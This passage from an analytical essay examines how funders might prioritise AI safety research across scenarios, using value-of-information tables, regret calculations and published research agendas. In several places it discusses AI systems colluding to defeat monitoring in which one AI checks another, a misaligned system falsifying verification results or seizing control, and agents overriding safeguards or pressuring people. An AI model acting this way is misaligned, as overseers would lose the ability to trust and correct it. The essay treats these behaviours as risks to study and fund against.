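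AI safety has no equivalent of the water agency's model, which analysts could build from rainfall records and known costs. The scores in the example are guesses, and running them through a thousand simulations wouldn't make them more accurate. But funders can still ask the question that Lempert and colleagues put to decision-makers: what would we have to believe to prefer the other option? Lempert (2014) extends this question to ethical views in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*. He suggests identifying which combinations of factual and ethical views change the ranking, then looking for actions that people with many different views can accept.

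### Finding out before choosing

The value of information is how much better a funder can expect to do by learning something before it chooses. If the three scenarios are equally likely, the funder picks verification and expects a score of 5. Here is what it could expect if it learned something first:

| What the funder learns | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there will be a race | 5.7 | 0.7 |
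| Whether people will gradually lose influence | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Whether one misaligned system will try to seize control | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Which of the three scenarios will happen | 7.3 | 2.3 |

Learning about the race helps least, because the funder was already going to choose the programme that suits a race.

Real research is less reliable. A study that predicts whether the first scenario is coming, and is right 80 per cent of the time, would be worth about 0.7, half as much as certain knowledge. A study that is right 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing for this decision. A positive result would raise the probability of the first scenario from 33 to 43 per cent, the point where alignment and verification are equally good, and a negative result would leave verification ahead, so neither would give the funder a reason to switch.

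*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises funders to support research that reduces uncertainty relevant to decisions. It also favours investments useful in many scenarios, such as evaluation standards and monitoring, but warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives by 2029. Delay can change which safety work is the best choice. If verification tools came so late that they did half as much good in every scenario, alignment would have the smallest worst-case regret, 5 compared with 6 for each of the other options.

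### How people have set priorities in practice

Most published scenario analyses end with a list of things worth doing, but it is hard to find a funder or institute that says a scenario changed what it funds.

Critch and Krueger discuss 29 research directions in *ARCHES*. They give each one a scenario in which it could help and consider its possible side effects, but they explicitly don't argue for any order of priority. Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, did score ten existing areas, and called his scores "entirely subjective". Six of them are:

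| Research area | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (making an AI system's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several agents together by trial and error) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
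| Preference learning (teaching AI what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critch worries a lot about interactions between AI systems, but he gives multi-agent learning a low score because he expects companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast machines that might endanger people. He prefers research that makes future regulation feasible. If nobody knows how to make an AI system accountable, a company can tell a regulator that accountability is impossible. That claim is harder to make once researchers have published a method.

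The scores depend heavily on who gives them. One reader who filled in the same table from intuition gave preference learning an 8 and computational social choice a 3.

Hammond and colleagues list 40 research directions, and most of their recommendations fall into three groups. On evaluation, they want developers to test agents together for manipulation, collusion and attempts to override safeguards, and researchers to study how well such tests match real deployments. On mitigation, they suggest secure protocols for interactions between agents. They also suggest taking methods by which agents reward one another and applying them to the most capable models. On collaboration, they want AI researchers to learn from the regulation of financial markets, and to work with other specialists on deciding who is liable when no single system caused the harm. They don't say in their summary which of these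 to fund first.

The Centre for Future Generations used its scenarios to recommend that governments hire more technical experts, make policy faster and combine scenarios with numerical projections. It also concludes that futures without major disruption are unlikely. It has evidence for this from present uses of AI, but the scenarios can't add much support because the centre chose them without estimating how likely they were.

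*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments work out which capabilities each scenario calls for, as the American disaster agency FEMA already does for other emergencies. They would then choose the capabilities that are useful in many futures, add cheap protection against the worst futures, and repeat the exercise whenever agreed warning signs appear. This seems more practical than minimising regret, because it takes account of what each measure costs.

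*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts research by the stage at which it helps: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society resilient when something goes wrong. These are meant to provide several layers of defence, so that one failure needn't lead to disaster. This resembles the mixed budget in the example, but a funder would still have to decide how much to spend on each layer.

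### Alignment first, cooperation first, or both?

Those who put alignment first argue that people can't trust an agreement with an AI system if they don't know its goals. Many verification schemes would also rely on AI to analyse what inspectors find, and a misaligned system could falsify the results. Aligned systems could help people negotiate and draft agreements.

Those who put cooperation first reply that aligned systems can still serve rivals in a destructive race, much as Tom's and Maria's assistants served them faithfully but lost the deal. Critch goes further, arguing that alignment research is generally unhelpful for preventing human extinction because it brings powerful systems into use sooner and leaves less time to agree on treaties.

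Critch's argument depends on how companies decide when to release a system. If they release it once its reliability reaches a fixed level, better alignment research brings the release forward without making the released system safer. But if they weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, better research also makes the released system safer. Companies probably do some of both, so alignment research may speed up deployment and still make released systems somewhat safer.

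The number of systems also matters. Critch calculates that to have even a 55 per cent chance of getting through a million risky operations without a catastrophe, each operation has to be about 99.99994 per cent safe. A system that looks very well aligned when a single copy is tested may fall far short of that.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that alignment in the usual sense is not enough, because of how developers build AI systems. Developers train and test them on data and benchmarks that don't respond, unlike the restaurants that started overbooking. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change it. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to be cooperative, and they answer several objections:

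- A clever enough system could predict how others will adapt. They reply that its release would create situations without precedent, and that people would react to the predictions themselves. Even a correct prediction would give people no say in the outcome.
- Competition will weed out uncooperative systems. They reply that this works only if others can recognise a cheat and respond before the damage builds up, which is hard when AI agents are so easy to rename.
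- One well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than a crowd of systems. They reply that it would still have to deal with people, institutions and other software, and that nothing would compensate for a small error in its alignment.

These replies show that isolated training doesn't guarantee cooperation, but they don't show that cooperation is unlikely. Models learn from text full of human cooperation, and some of that cooperation may carry over to their behavior, as it perhaps did for the Claude agents in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. But the GPT-4o agents in that experiment did badly, so developers can't count on this happening.

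Making AI systems better at cooperating could also do harm. Critch warns that research on cooperation between machines may make it easier for them to collude and leave people out. Collusion would defeat safety methods in which one AI system checks another. An assistant that is good at working out what someone wants can find a deal that suits them, but it can also find ways to pressure them.

This risk would appear as a negative score in the scoring example. Suppose a fourth programme trains AI systems to cooperate and scores 8 in a race and 5 against gradual loss of influence. In the first scenario it scores −2, because it helps the misaligned system win the cooperation of the systems meant to monitor it. If the other two scenarios are equally likely, this programme is the best choice only when the first scenario has a probability below 1/7. Someone who takes misalignment seriously should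 therefore usually favour tools that let people see what agents are doing over skills that agents can use among themselves.

The case for doing both depends on whether a good future needs alignment and cooperation together, or whether either would be enough. Suppose alignment has an 80 per cent chance of success and cooperation 20 per cent, independently of each other. A funder can raise one of them by 10 percentage points:

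| | Chance of a good future now | After improving alignment | After improving cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both are necessary** | 16% | 18% | 24% |
| **Either is enough** | 84% | 92% | 86% |

If alignment and cooperation are both necessary, money does more good in the area that is further behind. If either is enough, it does more good in the area that is further ahead. The worst scenarios look more like the first case, because a sufficiently powerful misaligned system can break any treaty, and governments with perfectly aligned weapons can still fight a war. This favours funding whichever area is further behind, unless progress there is much more expensive, but it doesn't show which area that is. Hammond and colleagues think researchers have neglected multi-agent risks, but they also say that the alignment of single systems is far from solved.

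### What a set of scenarios can leave out

A funder who relies on a set of scenarios also relies on the assumptions behind it. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, discarded futures in which alignment fails without automated AI research. Work that would help mainly in those futures will look useless to anyone who consults only that set.

The way authors divide up the future can also affect the choice. Suppose they write the misaligned-system scenario as two stories, and the funder gives every story equal weight. That scenario's share rises from a third to a half, and alignment overtakes verification without any new evidence. The split doesn't affect a choice based on worst-case regret, because a second copy of a scenario doesn't change the worst case.

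But regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose another programme scores 10 against a single misaligned system and 0 in the other two scenarios. Its worst-case regret is 7, so a funder who follows the rule won't choose it. But it raises the best score in the first scenario from 8 to 10, which raises verification's worst-case regret from 4 to 6. Alignment's stays at 5, so the funder should now switch from verification to alignment because of a programme it rejected. Many decision theorists count this against the rule.

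Funders may also overlook some options because of how they define the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a community that automatically gives low priority to work outside the methods of safety engineering will probably end up less safe, since it may miss important theoretical or social research. Reviewers have limited time to consider every kind of work, but a funder can at least ask people from outside the field to suggest options before anyone assigns scores.

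Finally, the example treats the scenarios as fixed, but safety work can change which one happens. Paz argues that a policy alters the system it acts on, so policymakers should treat it as a hypothesis to test and revise. A verification programme might make a race less likely as well as less harmful, and the table includes only the second benefit. The programme might also reassure governments so much that they neglect the gradual loss of influence.

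### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls scenario planning critical for strategists in times of radical uncertainty. Much of the support for it comes from success stories. For example, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how the delivery company UPS bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001, after a scenario about a deregulated global market persuaded its managers. The same article calls such examples anecdotal and says there is almost no empirical evidence about how scenario planning affects executives' judgement.

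The few studies measure different things:

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meissner and Wulf | 252 graduate management students | Less framing bias, and better decisions by the students' own account |
| Bodin and colleagues | Staff of four companies | A shift towards more intuitive ways of deciding |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | Executives in a workshop | Choices often changed a great deal, but confidence didn't |

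Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the wording of the same options changes, for example from lives lost to lives saved. The experiment by Meissner and Wulf (2013) is encouraging because scenario planning had a better effect on decision quality than other planning tools. But the students rated their own decisions, and people who put effort into an exercise may well think that it helped.

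Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, report a quasi-experiment, in which they didn't assign people to groups at random, so other events at the companies could explain part of the change. It is also unclear whether deciding more intuitively is an improvement. Intuition works well for experienced people who get quick feedback on their mistakes, but nobody has had such feedback on superintelligence.

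The executives whom MIT Sloan Management Review describes tended to move towards more flexible choices and to think more about long-term value. They were about as confident in their new choices as in their old ones, which suggests that their confidence was a poor guide in at least one case. The workshop shows that scenarios can change what experienced people choose. Researchers would have had to follow the results for years to learn whether the new choices were better.

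None of these studies concerns AI. A funder of safety research could run a small test by giving scenarios to a random half of its reviewers before they score proposals. If both halves ranked the proposals the same way, the scenarios would have made no difference to its spending. If the rankings differed, the funder could ask the reviewers which probability or score they had changed, and check whether they had a good reason.
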